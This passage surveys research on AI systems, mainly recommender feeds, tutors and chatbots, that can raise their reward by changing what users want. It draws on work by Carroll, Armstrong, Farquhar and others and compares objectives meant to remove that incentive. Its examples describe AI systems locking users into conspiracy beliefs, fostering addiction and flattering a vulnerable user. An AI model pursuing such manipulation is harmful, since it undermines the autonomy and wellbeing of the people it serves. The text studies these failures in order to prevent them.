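The same hope appears in earlier work on AI systems that learn what people want while acting on what they have learned so far. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) asked what would prevent such a system from steering what it learns. In their example, a child asks one parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer. The child will get a reward of 10 for aiming to be a banker and 1 for aiming to be a doctor. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother is a way of choosing the easier goal and teaches the child nothing.

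Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. To define the term, let $h_n$ be the complete history of what the AI has done and observed, and let the learning process $\rho$ assign each reward function $R$ a probability given that history. The average reward function at the end is then

$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R.$$

The process is unriggable if, from any point in the history onwards, the expected value of $e_\rho(h_n)$ is the same for every policy the AI might follow. The AI may still learn a lot, but it can't expect to push the result towards one reward function rather than another. Without this property, an AI may choose a policy that is certain to do worse by every reward function it is considering, because the policy changes which one it ends up learning.

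An AI can still manipulate a learning process that is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the AI can choose to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Rewarding a white win and rewarding a black win each have a probability of one half whether or not the AI makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the AI will make the swap, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

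The stronger property, uninfluenceable learning, rules this out. A process is uninfluenceable if there is a fixed rule $\eta$ that gives the probability of each reward function in each possible environment $\mu$, such that

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n).$$

In an uninfluenceable process, the right reward function depends only on what the world is like, and the AI's history is just evidence about that. The child's case qualifies if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either one then reveals an answer that was already fixed. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that an unriggable process is equivalent in expectation to an uninfluenceable one if the set of possible environments is large enough.

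Initial reward fits this definition if the user's wishes at step 0 are a fact that the AI can discover but not change. For many subjects in an open-ended feed, there may be no such fact. In the comments on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, an earlier post on the idea, one reader thought that people probably start out with narrow values, such as having a nice time now, but not with preferences about long-term outcomes detailed enough to act on. Another replied that a person's values are already implicit in the algorithm their brain is running. A user who has never thought about marathons will still rate them if asked, but it is hard to say how much weight that rating should have in choosing her feed for the next ten years.

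Even where the fact exists, the definition doesn't guarantee that it is the right one to learn. A system that never learns anything is uninfluenceable, and so is one that finds out what the user wanted at the start and does the opposite. Uninfluenceability also protects only the AI's record of what the person wants, and doesn't stop the AI from changing the person.

An AI scored by what the user initially wanted can still raise its score by controlling what the user wants later. The user's later cognitive states do not appear in the reward function $R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, but people act on what they want, so those states affect what happens in the world, which the function scores.

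### Lock-in

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the feed first records his preferences, as some users of any large feed will be. Initial reward then adds up influenced Bob's scores, so the best policy is to show him conspiracy content at every step. If he drops his beliefs for a moment, the best policy is to bring him back to them, although natural Bob scores that at −100. Keeping a person at preferences they would otherwise have outgrown is called lock-in. Carroll and colleagues borrowed the term from a debate about whether advanced AI could freeze the values of entire societies, and applied it to one person and one system.

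Their second example is a therapy chatbot. Much of the point of therapy is to change the client's judgement. But if the chatbot learns a client's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it will keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would soon have begun to question them.

An AI can also cause lock-in by obstructing the user. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together, where a human player is partnered with a robot. The player's taste is a number from 0 (cares only about delivering plates) to 1 (cares only about delivering onions). Doing a job makes the player like it more, so each delivered onion moves the number halfway to 1. A player who starts at 0 might put one onion in a pot because it was on the way, which would move them to 0.5 and interest them in a different way of playing. A robot that maximises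 initial reward has an incentive to stop the player from delivering that first onion, even where delivering it would have raised the player's reward.

Designers can ask people again from time to time and retrain the AI on their new answers, which helps if people have changed since the last time. But if a month of the feed has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will sincerely tell the designers that he wants more of the same, and the new record will match the old one.

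### Letting the person develop as they would have

Bob's trouble is that the record stands still, whereas without the AI he would have moved on. Natural-shifts reward lets the judge develop too, along the path the person would have taken under the inaction policy:

$$U_{\text{NS}}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

For each step, the inner sum covers every cognitive state the person might have been in by then without the AI. It weights the score the person would give in each state by the probability of that state. The AI's actions can't change these probabilities, so it can't influence the preferences used to judge it.

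In the model, Bob reverts to natural Bob as soon as the AI stops influencing him. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, influenced Bob therefore scores the first step and natural Bob scores the rest. Over ten steps, always influencing him earns $100 - 9 \times 100 = -800$ and never influencing him earns $-100 + 9 \times 10 = -10$. The best policy is to show him conspiracy content once and then stop, which earns 190, whereas under initial reward the AI would show it to him at every step.

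This repair depends on setting the starting point once. Deployed systems often replan from the user's current state, and Carroll and colleagues work out what their objectives recommend in that case. The AI judges the first step of each new plan by the present, influenced Bob's preferences, so it shows him conspiracy content. That keeps him a believer, and the next plan starts from the same place. Bob is locked in again, even though each plan would release him one step later.

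This objective also gives an AI no reason to help people develop in ways they would not have managed without it. If the user in the recurring example would have taken up running next spring anyway, because a friend was going to invite her, the feed can start showing her marathon videos then. If she would never have taken it up, the feed has no reason to show her any. The tired woman with the AI personal trainer, in the example that shares Bob's numbers, stays on the couch. This is a severe limitation for a tutor or a therapist, but perhaps less so for a feed, whose users mostly didn't sign up for self-improvement.

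Natural-shifts reward also brings back the need for a common scale, since it adds up scores from several selves. The consequences are milder than under real-time reward, because the weights stay the same whatever the AI does, so it can't gain by moving someone into a state of mind in which they score generously. But the designer now needs to know how each user would have developed without the system, which is much harder to find out than what they want today.

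### The writer's curse

Both objectives are meant to give the AI no reason to change people, but sometimes a person's original wishes give it one. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He has never pursued it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but if he became a poet, he would hate it.

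Under initial reward, the best policy is to turn Derek into a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one. Once he is unhappy, he scores each step at −10, which comes to −10,000 over a thousand steps. These scores don't affect the policy, however low they are, because only the ambitious Derek's scores count. Natural-shifts reward gives the same result, because Derek would have stayed ambitious if the assistant had left him alone, so the ambitious Derek's scores are still the ones used.

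Derek's change of heart does not itself help the AI, since he would be just as good a poet if he enjoyed it. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, which they admit is rather implausible, the AI gets its result by changing the person's mind. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. By making him anxious about dehydration, the AI can persuade him to aim for three. He then drinks two, which his original self scores as perfect but his new, anxious self scores at −5.

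Ignoring the user's later selves also means ignoring their complaints. Real-time reward over a long horizon at least discourages clickbait, because a disillusioned user gives lower scores. Under initial reward, those lower scores don't count, so the best policy is to serve clickbait at every step. Natural-shifts reward has the same best policy, because the user would not have become disillusioned without the clickbait.

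After the change, Derek is averse to the life of a poet itself, so the assistant is making him suffer for a goal he no longer has. Before the change, he wanted to write poetry even at the cost of his happiness, and people are entitled to care about things other than happiness. That would be a good defence of the assistant if he were miserable but still wanted to be a poet. He also never gave an instruction like Alice's, and his failure to pursue poetry on his own is some evidence that his ambition was weaker than it sounded.

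Asking again what the user wants helps Derek, although it didn't help Bob. If the assistant maximises initial reward but replans from Derek's current preferences, it stops pushing him once he is unhappy. Updating the recorded preferences can therefore stop influence that people come to regret. It doesn't stop influence that makes people approve of what was done to them, which is the kind that gave designers a reason to trust people's earlier preferences.

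### A simulated recommender that stays close to natural shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to apply these ideas in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each simulated user's preferences and each post as directions on a circle, with engagement highest when the two matched. Users tended to drift towards preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers also made users' choices less random in certain regions of the circle, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there.

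They estimated the users' development in two stages. First, they trained a neural network on 7,500 short histories of what earlier recommenders had shown and what users had picked. To predict a user's next choice, the network had to estimate the user's preferences and convert them into a choice using a formula the researchers supplied. They then ran the network forward under recommenders that were not in its training data, feeding each simulated choice back in as if the user had made it. To estimate natural shifts, they used a recommender that picks content at random. They would have preferred to know how people would develop if they could see all the available content and choose freely among it, but nobody has data on such people.

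Their penalised recommender scored each item a user picked by the user's current preferences (real-time reward), their initial preferences (initial reward) and the preferences they would have had under the random recommender (natural-shifts reward). It maximised the sum of the three, weighted equally. The table gives the results when the researchers used the simulation's true rules for both training and evaluation. A short-sighted recommender considers only the next step.

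| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender that maximised engagement drove users into one small region of preferences, where they were highly engaged with content that their earlier selves would have valued at roughly nothing. The short-sighted recommender had the same effect to a lesser degree. Under the penalised long-horizon recommender, preferences stayed much closer to where they began and to where they would have drifted anyway. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30% that the researchers describe as slight but few companies would.

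The higher sums are weak evidence that users were better off, because the penalised systems were trained to maximise that sum. A more informative test is whether the method works without access to the true rules, as it would have to with real people. When the researchers trained and evaluated the long-horizon systems using only the learned network, the network ranked them correctly. But it was least accurate about the engagement-only system, which changed people most, and overestimated that system's sum as 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised system was nearly right.

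Forecasting is also harder for users who have been on a platform for years, because the platform has already shaped the preferences from which any forecast would start. Carroll and colleagues propose using later behaviour to infer what someone wanted when they joined, and then simulating a different history from there. They acknowledge that they designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and that real preferences depend on beliefs about far more than what a feed is likely to show next. A random feed is also not the same as no feed, because in the simulation it made people's preferences drift too, in the opposite direction from the other recommenders.

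### When the world changes and the record does not

Lock-in does harm mainly when people's original preferences stop serving them well. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero studied this case in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Google DeepMind, July 2026) by simulating 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. In the simulation, a person's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space, and a second, moving point marks the values that would best suit current conditions. Learning from experience draws people towards the moving point, and they also drift towards their friends' values. Each assistant keeps a running record of its user's past values and pulls the user back towards those values.

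The assistant has two parameters, the strength of its pull, $\alpha$, and the fraction $\lambda$ of the gap between its record and the user's present values that it closes at each step. When conditions changed steadily, a stronger pull left people worse adapted and lowered their welfare. It also slowed their recovery from sudden upheavals. After one extreme shock, people with $\alpha = 0.1$ recovered quickly, while those with $\alpha = 0.5$ remained stuck with values that no longer suited their circumstances. They still used their assistants heavily, because usage in the model depends on whether the assistant's record matches the user's values, and both were out of date in the same way.

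For one person without friends, under steady change, Tomašev and colleagues derive how far the person's values trail behind the best-adapted ones. Measured in steps of change, the lag is

$$\frac{1}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $w$ is how fast the person learns from experience. With their default value of $w = 0.05$, someone with no assistant is 20 steps behind. An assistant with $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$ doubles that to 40, and raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 makes it 120. If the stronger assistant also updates faster, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the lag falls back to 40. Even at $\lambda = 1$, where the record is only a single step old, it is 30, so faster updating offsets only part of the loss. At the other extreme, an assistant that never updates is the nearest equivalent to initial reward, and its user falls further and further behind.

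The direction of these results follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, which are that there is always a best set of values for the times, that people left to themselves move towards it, and that the assistant's only effect on their values is to hold them back. Tomašev and colleagues disclaim any ethical conclusion and note that resisting social change can be morally necessary. If society's values were getting worse, the same anchor would protect people. The formula is more useful for showing how the harm grows, which depends on the strength of the pull relative to how quickly the record is updated. A weak pull towards an old record can do as much harm as a strong pull towards a fairly recent one.

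Fast updating has no drawback in this model because the assistant only copies its user and has no score to raise by steering them. A recommender that maximises engagement can raise its score that way. If it quickly updates its record of what each user wants, the record will include the changes the recommender has caused, and it will again be maximising something close to real-time reward.

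## Removing the incentive to influence

An AI may be able to raise its score by changing the person it serves, whichever of that person's past, present or future selves does the scoring. Some researchers would therefore rather stop the AI from steering people at all, so that designers need not decide which steering is good. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) points out that specifying which preferences a user ought to have would be an unenviable task. There may be no defensible ranking of political views, and if there is one, we might not trust a recommender system's designers to describe it. They would not need a ranking if changing users' views in any direction did nothing to raise the system's score.

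Designers can try to remove the AI's incentive to influence what users want in three ways. They can limit how far ahead the AI plans, so that it doesn't change users for a later gain. They can forbid it from changing users, or they can exclude from its score anything it gains by changing them.

### Looking only one step ahead

Under myopic reward, the AI chooses whatever the person, as they are now, scores highest at the next step:

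$$a_t \in \arg\max_a \ \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a, s_{t+1})\right].$$

The system optimizes over a single step, so it ignores the later approval that made influencing Bob worthwhile under real-time reward, and it does not influence natural Bob. The designer doesn't need to predict how Bob would have developed or put his different selves on a common scale, because only one self scores each choice.

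But the same rule keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he is already one when he joins. It also fails Derek, the would-be poet, because his ambitious self scores the first step.

A single step can also leave room for a lot of manipulation. If each reply from a chatbot counts as one step, the usual form of RLHF is myopic, because it trains the model to earn a high rating for its next reply and ignores the rest of the conversation. But a model can easily flatter the user within one reply. The chatbot trained on simulated users' approval usually needed only a turn or two to exploit someone like Pedro, a user in Carroll's talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (2024). Pedro has a methamphetamine addiction, which is recorded in the chatbot's memory.

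### What a longer horizon changes

Some researchers recommend a short horizon to avoid influence, but others have found influence at a horizon of one step or suggested that a longer horizon would remove it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by distinguishing three effects.

A longer training horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, and those that work over a shorter horizon remain available. If it takes 50 well-chosen posts to draw someone into a political movement, a system trained with a 10-step horizon can't carry out the whole plan during training, so it can't learn that the plan works.

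A longer horizon can also make the gains from influence outweigh the losses. In Bob's example, this happens only when the horizon is at least three steps. Theorem 1 generalises this effect.

The remaining effect is the opposite, since some harm appears only over a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a feed that can show either news or clickbait. Clickbait gets more engagement at first, but it disillusions users, who then give the feed lower scores. Suppose, for illustration, that a user who trusts the feed scores clickbait at 3 and news at 2, that a disillusioned user scores clickbait at 0 and news at 1, and that lost trust never returns.

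| Policy | Total over 1 step | Total over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clickbait first, then news | 3 | 12 |
| News throughout | 2 | 20 |
| News until the last step, then clickbait | 3 | 21 |

A system that plans only one step ahead serves clickbait to every user who still trusts it. The best ten-step plan saves clickbait for the end, when there are no later steps for the lost trust to affect. If the system instead makes a new ten-step plan at every step, it never reaches the end of a plan, so it always serves news. Carroll and colleagues' version of the example leads to the same policies.

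Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Companies have a financial motive to avoid it, since annoyed users may leave. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) models this situation, in which the content that earns the most now may not be what keeps people coming back. But a longer horizon only reveals harms that eventually lower the score. It can reveal disillusionment, because disillusioned users click less, but it misses addiction, which makes users click more. A company that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait could therefore give its feed both the time and the incentive to make people addicted. Carroll and colleagues present this as a hypothetical, and whether deployed systems find such strategies remains an open question.

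Influence can yield more reward than inaction at intermediate horizons even when it yields less at short and long ones. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed cases, inaction gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9 in the third, and one less in each step after that. Over five steps, influence totals 4 and inaction 5. Over six, influence leads by 10 to 6, and it stays ahead up to a horizon of 15. At 16 steps it falls behind, 15 to 16, and it remains behind at all longer horizons. A designer who tested this system at horizons of 3 and 20 would see no influence at either and might wrongly conclude that a horizon of 10 was safe.

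### How one-step choices can add up to a plan

It can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Many recommenders choose one item at a time but rank items by a longer-term prediction. In 2016, for example, YouTube ranked videos by how long it expected users to keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeatedly retraining such a system can turn it into a long-horizon planner. They supplied a proof because they knew of no published one, though they had found that some people who build recommenders were already aware of the result.

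Let $\hat Q_{i-1}(s,a)$ be the system's prediction, after round $i-1$ of training, of the long-term metric if it shows item $a$ to a user in situation $s$. In the next round, the feed always shows the item with the highest prediction:

$$\pi_i(s) = \arg\max_a \hat Q_{i-1}(s,a).$$

The company records how users respond to this feed, retrains the predictor on the new data and starts again. Each prediction includes whatever happens after item $a$, which depends on what the feed shows later. Picking the item with the highest prediction therefore improves the present choice while taking the feed's later choices as given. After retraining, the predictions reflect the improved feed, and the next round improves on that. This alternation is called policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method for finding the best long-horizon policy.

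Repeated retraining can produce a feed that behaves as if it had planned to change its users' tastes, even if no version of the feed compares whole sequences of videos. In an example with invented numbers, a session consists of three videos, and a user watches ordinary videos for 10 minutes each. She watches an introductory conspiracy video for only 2 minutes, but afterwards she would watch other conspiracy videos for 30 minutes each. At first, the feed usually follows the introduction with ordinary videos, so sessions that start with it last about 22 minutes, compared with 30 for ordinary sessions. But a few users happen to see another conspiracy video after the introduction, and they stay longer. So after the first retraining, the feed shows conspiracy videos to anyone who has seen the introduction. Sessions that start with the introduction now last 62 minutes, so after the second retraining,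 the feed shows it to everyone.

The argument depends on several conditions:

- The predictions must be accurate, including for items the current feed seldom shows. In the example, some users must still come across the introduction after the first retraining, perhaps through a search, or the company will never record the 62-minute sessions.
- The system's description of the user's situation must include whatever affects later behaviour, such as having seen the introduction.
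- Users and available content must not change too much between rounds for other reasons.
- The feed must actually show the item with the highest prediction. Real feeds often filter and reorder their selections to add variety.

The first condition is hardest to meet when people change slowly. According to *Advantage Amplification* (2019), a recommender's policy can affect a user's hidden state over as many as 10,000 to 100,000 steps, while differences in immediate reward are often much larger than the long-term effect of any single recommendation. A predictor may well miss such an effect even if it is large in total. The metric also limits how far ahead the system can effectively optimize. Session watch time covers only the current session, whereas a prediction of whether the user will still be a customer next year could reward changes that take months.

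Retraining is one example of a more general problem. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and warn that a change in the training procedure can reveal it. In their simple test, a learner can improve its results either as intended or by changing the conditions it will face later. A myopic learner, which considers only the current step, should ignore the second option. But it may start using that option if the designers train many copies at once and repeatedly replace the worst performers with copies of the best, because this process rewards results over a longer period than any one learner considers. A company that tries several versions of its feed and keeps the one with the best retention after three months selects in a similar way, even if every version is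 myopic.

### Forbidding the change

Instead of relying on the horizon, a designer can make the absence of influence a condition. Carroll and colleagues' constrained real-time reward does so:

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}\left[U_{\text{RT}}(\xi)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

This constraint lets the AI satisfy people as much as it can, but only with policies under which their states of mind develop exactly as they would have without it. Under natural-shifts reward, that natural development was only the standard for evaluating the AI, which could still change the person. That is how Derek became a miserable poet. With the constraint, the assistant leaves both Derek and Bob alone. The AI also can't make people easier to please, which removes the most dangerous feature of real-time reward.

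The constraint leaves very little for the AI to do. Taken literally, it could forbid an assistant to tell a user that her train is late, since learning a fact can count as a change of cognitive state. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy. They suggest the objective as a way to guarantee no influence, but admit that it may be too conservative to be practical. A separate proposal, discussed later, allows some influence up to a bound.

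Requiring an exact match with natural development can force the AI to steer people. Suppose Bob's friends would have turned him into a conspiracy theorist within a year if the feed didn't exist, but he now spends his evenings on the feed instead of with them. To satisfy the constraint, the feed would have to make him a conspiracy theorist itself.

The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as inaction because they expect a feed ranked by upvotes to show news by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If the default were clickbait, users would become disillusioned under the inaction policy, and the constraint would require the feed to disillusion them too.

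### Leaving out reward that comes through the person

Farquhar and colleagues propose a less drastic approach. They divide the state of the world into a robust part, which the AI may use freely to raise its score, and a delicate part, which it should not use as a means to an end. Something is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and if deliberately acting on it can easily harm it. Their example is a person's political beliefs. The price of the bandwidth that videos use could belong to the robust part, since a company may know exactly how it wants to handle that cost.

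An AI can have an incentive to change its users' politics even if its reward function leaves politics out. A feed rewarded only for clicks can gain by making its users' politics more predictable, if predictable users are easier to serve. Farquhar and colleagues represent these effects in a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. The AI can have an incentive to control a user's beliefs only if some path of arrows leads from its action, through those beliefs, to its reward. Their path-specific objective excludes effects along these paths from what the AI maximizes, although its actions can still change users' beliefs.

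To score a possible action $a$, the AI first assumes some policy $\pi$ for its later choices. It then works out how the delicate part would develop if it took a default action $\bar a$ now instead, and calls the result $Z_{\bar a}$. Finally, it calculates the total reward it would get from taking $a$ and then following $\pi$, but with $Z_{\bar a}$ in place of what would really happen to the delicate part:

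$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the total reward. Since $Z_{\bar a}$ is the same for every action the AI considers, the AI can't raise an action's score by changing people's beliefs. Unlike a one-step system, it can still plan far ahead about everything else.

If the person's whole cognitive state is treated as delicate, this objective comes close to natural-shifts reward, and Carroll and colleagues class the two together. Both objectives favour clickbait if news is the default action, because they are calculated as if users will go on trusting the feed. The feed disillusions users even though it gains nothing by doing so, because the calculation leaves out both the gains and the losses that come from changes in users' cognitive states.

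A system can therefore influence people without having an incentive to do so. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) informally defines an AI as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. The path-specific feed has no incentive to disillusion anyone in that sense, though it does by Carroll and colleagues' broader definition. The narrower definition helps a designer find out why a system behaves as it does, but a disillusioned user has lost her trust in the feed whichever definition is used.

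Farquhar and colleagues accept that side effects remain. To make these tolerable, they further assume that the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable in this way, since most people can think for themselves and influences pull them in many directions.

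That analogy is weaker for a feed than for a clumsy hand, which pushes a box in all directions. A feed that picks the most clickable posts may push millions of people the same way every day, without anyone intending it. Farquhar and colleagues recognise that something statistically related to the reward can shift systematically even when the AI has no incentive to control it. They also say that nobody knows how to prove that a system is stable. Carroll and colleagues read Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender as evidence that many real settings are not stable.

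The objective is also hard to measure because experiments generally can't determine the quantities it needs when effects take more than one step. A company can show clickbait to one group of users for a month and news to another, but it can't observe how someone would respond to a month of clickbait while keeping the outlook of a person who had seen only news. The designers have to estimate that response with a model of how users change, and errors in the model carry over into the objective.

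### When influence is the purpose

Leaving people alone does the most harm in teaching and therapy, where the service is to change how people think. A pupil who dislikes algebra could come to like it after a few difficult weeks, but myopic reward gives an AI tutor no reason to set a frustrating exercise that will only help later. Under the constrained objective, the tutor must leave the pupil's understanding and interest as they would have been without the tutor. Under a path-specific objective that treats the pupil's mind as delicate, the tutor scores every lesson as if the pupil had learned only what the default lesson would have taught. Similarly, a therapy chatbot would get no credit for helping a client out of a harmful pattern of thought.

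A one-step system can get some foresight from an overseer. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind discusses a method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The AI considers only the reward for its next action, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of where the action is likely to lead. MONA is meant to stop AI systems from learning multi-step tricks for getting reward. It could suit an AI tutor well, since a teacher can approve the frustrating exercise for its later benefits. But the teacher then has to judge which changes in the pupil are good, and designers hoped to avoid that judgement by removing the incentive to influence.

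Designers who use path-specific objectives face the same judgement when they decide what counts as delicate. A company that makes an algebra tutor can sensibly exempt the pupil's knowledge of algebra and protect everything else. The choice is harder for a history tutor, because learning about a revolution may change a pupil's politics. Designers of an open-ended feed would have to decide whether to exempt or protect every interest a user might develop. Even a seemingly safe interest such as running could be hard to classify, because marathon videos might lead some users to become obsessed with their weight.

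## Judging by informed preferences or by wellbeing

Designers have to judge which changes in people are good, even if they hope to avoid it. For instance, they must decide which parts of a pupil's mind an AI tutor may change. Some philosophers and AI researchers would rather make that judgement openly. They hold that one standpoint is better than the others and that the AI should follow it, even if the user has never held it. That standpoint might be what the user would want if she were calm and knew all the facts, or it might be a theory of what makes a human life go well.

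### One standpoint for every step

Carroll and colleagues call this objective privileged reward:

$$U_{\text{PR}}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the cognitive state the designer considers right to judge from, and it stays the same at every step. Initial reward is the special case where $\theta^*$ is the person's first state, $\theta_0$. If the designer chooses natural Bob's state, the AI never shows Bob conspiracy content, even if he is already a believer when he joins. In the personal trainer story, the designer can choose the state in which the woman is glad of the exercise.

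Like initial reward, this objective needs no common scale for different selves. But nobody will ever know all the facts, so $\theta^*$ may be a state that no one could reach. An idealised $\theta^*$ may therefore conflict with the preferences of every self the person could become, in which case the AI would act against all of their wishes.

Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this objective if the designer picks a reward function that leads to good behaviour, but they doubt whether anyone can do so in a complex setting.

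### Why present wants can be poor guides

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable and used it to discuss adaptive preferences, which people form by ceasing to want what they can't have. If people want what they do because they lack options, satisfying those wants is weak evidence that they are well off. A government could satisfy more of its citizens just by lowering their hopes. Elster did not object to people deliberately deciding to want less, but the fox changes its mind without noticing.

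In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described severely malnourished women in rural India whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about these conditions and did not think of themselves as malnourished. An assistant that only asked them what they wanted would not have learned that they lacked clean water. Nussbaum instead proposes a list of capabilities, such as bodily health and taking part in politics, that everyone should have whether or not they currently ask for them.

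Addiction also makes people want things that are bad for them, often by their own account. Many smokers, for example, wish they didn't want to smoke. Kanwal and Tran point out that public health workers already consider it legitimate to change such wants, and that bioethicists ask whether a patient's consent is autonomous or comes from coercion or illness.

Supporters of an informed standpoint can also explain why the marathon videos seem fine and the conspiracy videos don't. Both users end up grateful, but the conspiracy theorist's gratitude depends on false beliefs. He would lose it if he knew the facts, while the runner would probably keep hers. None of the objectives based on past, present or future selves can draw that distinction, but one based on informed preferences could, even for topics that no designer has reviewed.

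Calling a preference adaptive can also be a way to dismiss what someone says about their own life. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has warned that people use this reasoning to discount disabled people who say their lives go well, even though disabled people know far more about those lives than the doubters do.

### From the ideal observer to extrapolated volition

In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and is impartial and calm. In 1979, Richard Brandt applied a related idea to a person's own desires. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant facts.

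These theories are called full-information accounts. In the version that Norlin (1995) describes, what is good for someone is what her fully informed self, as an "Ideal Advisor", would want her to pursue. Peter Railton had already emphasized advice in 1986. This emphasis matters because the two selves have different needs. A woman who knew everything about running would not need a beginner's guide, but she would want her actual self to read one.

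However, a fully informed advisor may not have a single set of preferences. To be fully informed about a life of running and a life of chess, the advisor would have to know what each is like to the person living it. The runner and the chess player value different things, so an advisor who took in both outlooks would face the disagreement that the designer hoped to escape. The philosopher David Sobel raised a problem of this kind in 1994. Facts may therefore not settle which of two good lives is better, even though they can show that a conspiracy theory is false.

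*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a future superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish to be and had matured further together. In the paper's introductory example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would respect his decision but not his volition, Yudkowsky's term for what Fred wants in the fuller sense.

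Yudkowsky's account of volition goes well beyond correcting factual errors. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if he hated less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky would therefore not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky wants the AI to be less willing to act when its extrapolation is less reliable. The extrapolation might be unpredictable (which he calls spread), contradict itself (muddle), or be hard to explain to the person as they are now (distance). These defects should weaken instructions to do something faster than they weaken warnings to stop. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify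 stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. By the same reasoning, it would be easier to justify designing a feed to withhold conspiracy content than designing it to turn someone into a runner.

But Yudkowsky did not write the proposal for feeds. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, reserves this approach for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can align it with complicated goals. The proposal also covers only what most people would agree on once their preferences were extrapolated, and that is unlikely to include anyone's hobbies.

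### Three recent proposals

Researchers have recently adapted these ideas to AI systems that people already use, mostly by relying less on extrapolation.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that AI systems and the institutions around them should follow people's values instead of their preferences. A ranking of options can't show whether someone puts career before relationships out of ambition or under social pressure. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which can record the reasons for people's values and how those values support one another. In one version, a value is a criterion people use to make choices that isn't merely a means to something else. If a user says she wants to live healthily, an assistant might find out that she cares about vitality and joy in movement, and help her pursue those instead of the best possible blood tests.

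Their main example is a method called moral graph elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants began by citing the Bible against abortion but found on reflection that they wanted the girl to be able to consult mentors she trusted. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is good evidence that people would accept the method, but weaker evidence that they can recognise wisdom, because a man whom a feed has turned into a conspiracy theorist would probably also say that he had become wiser.

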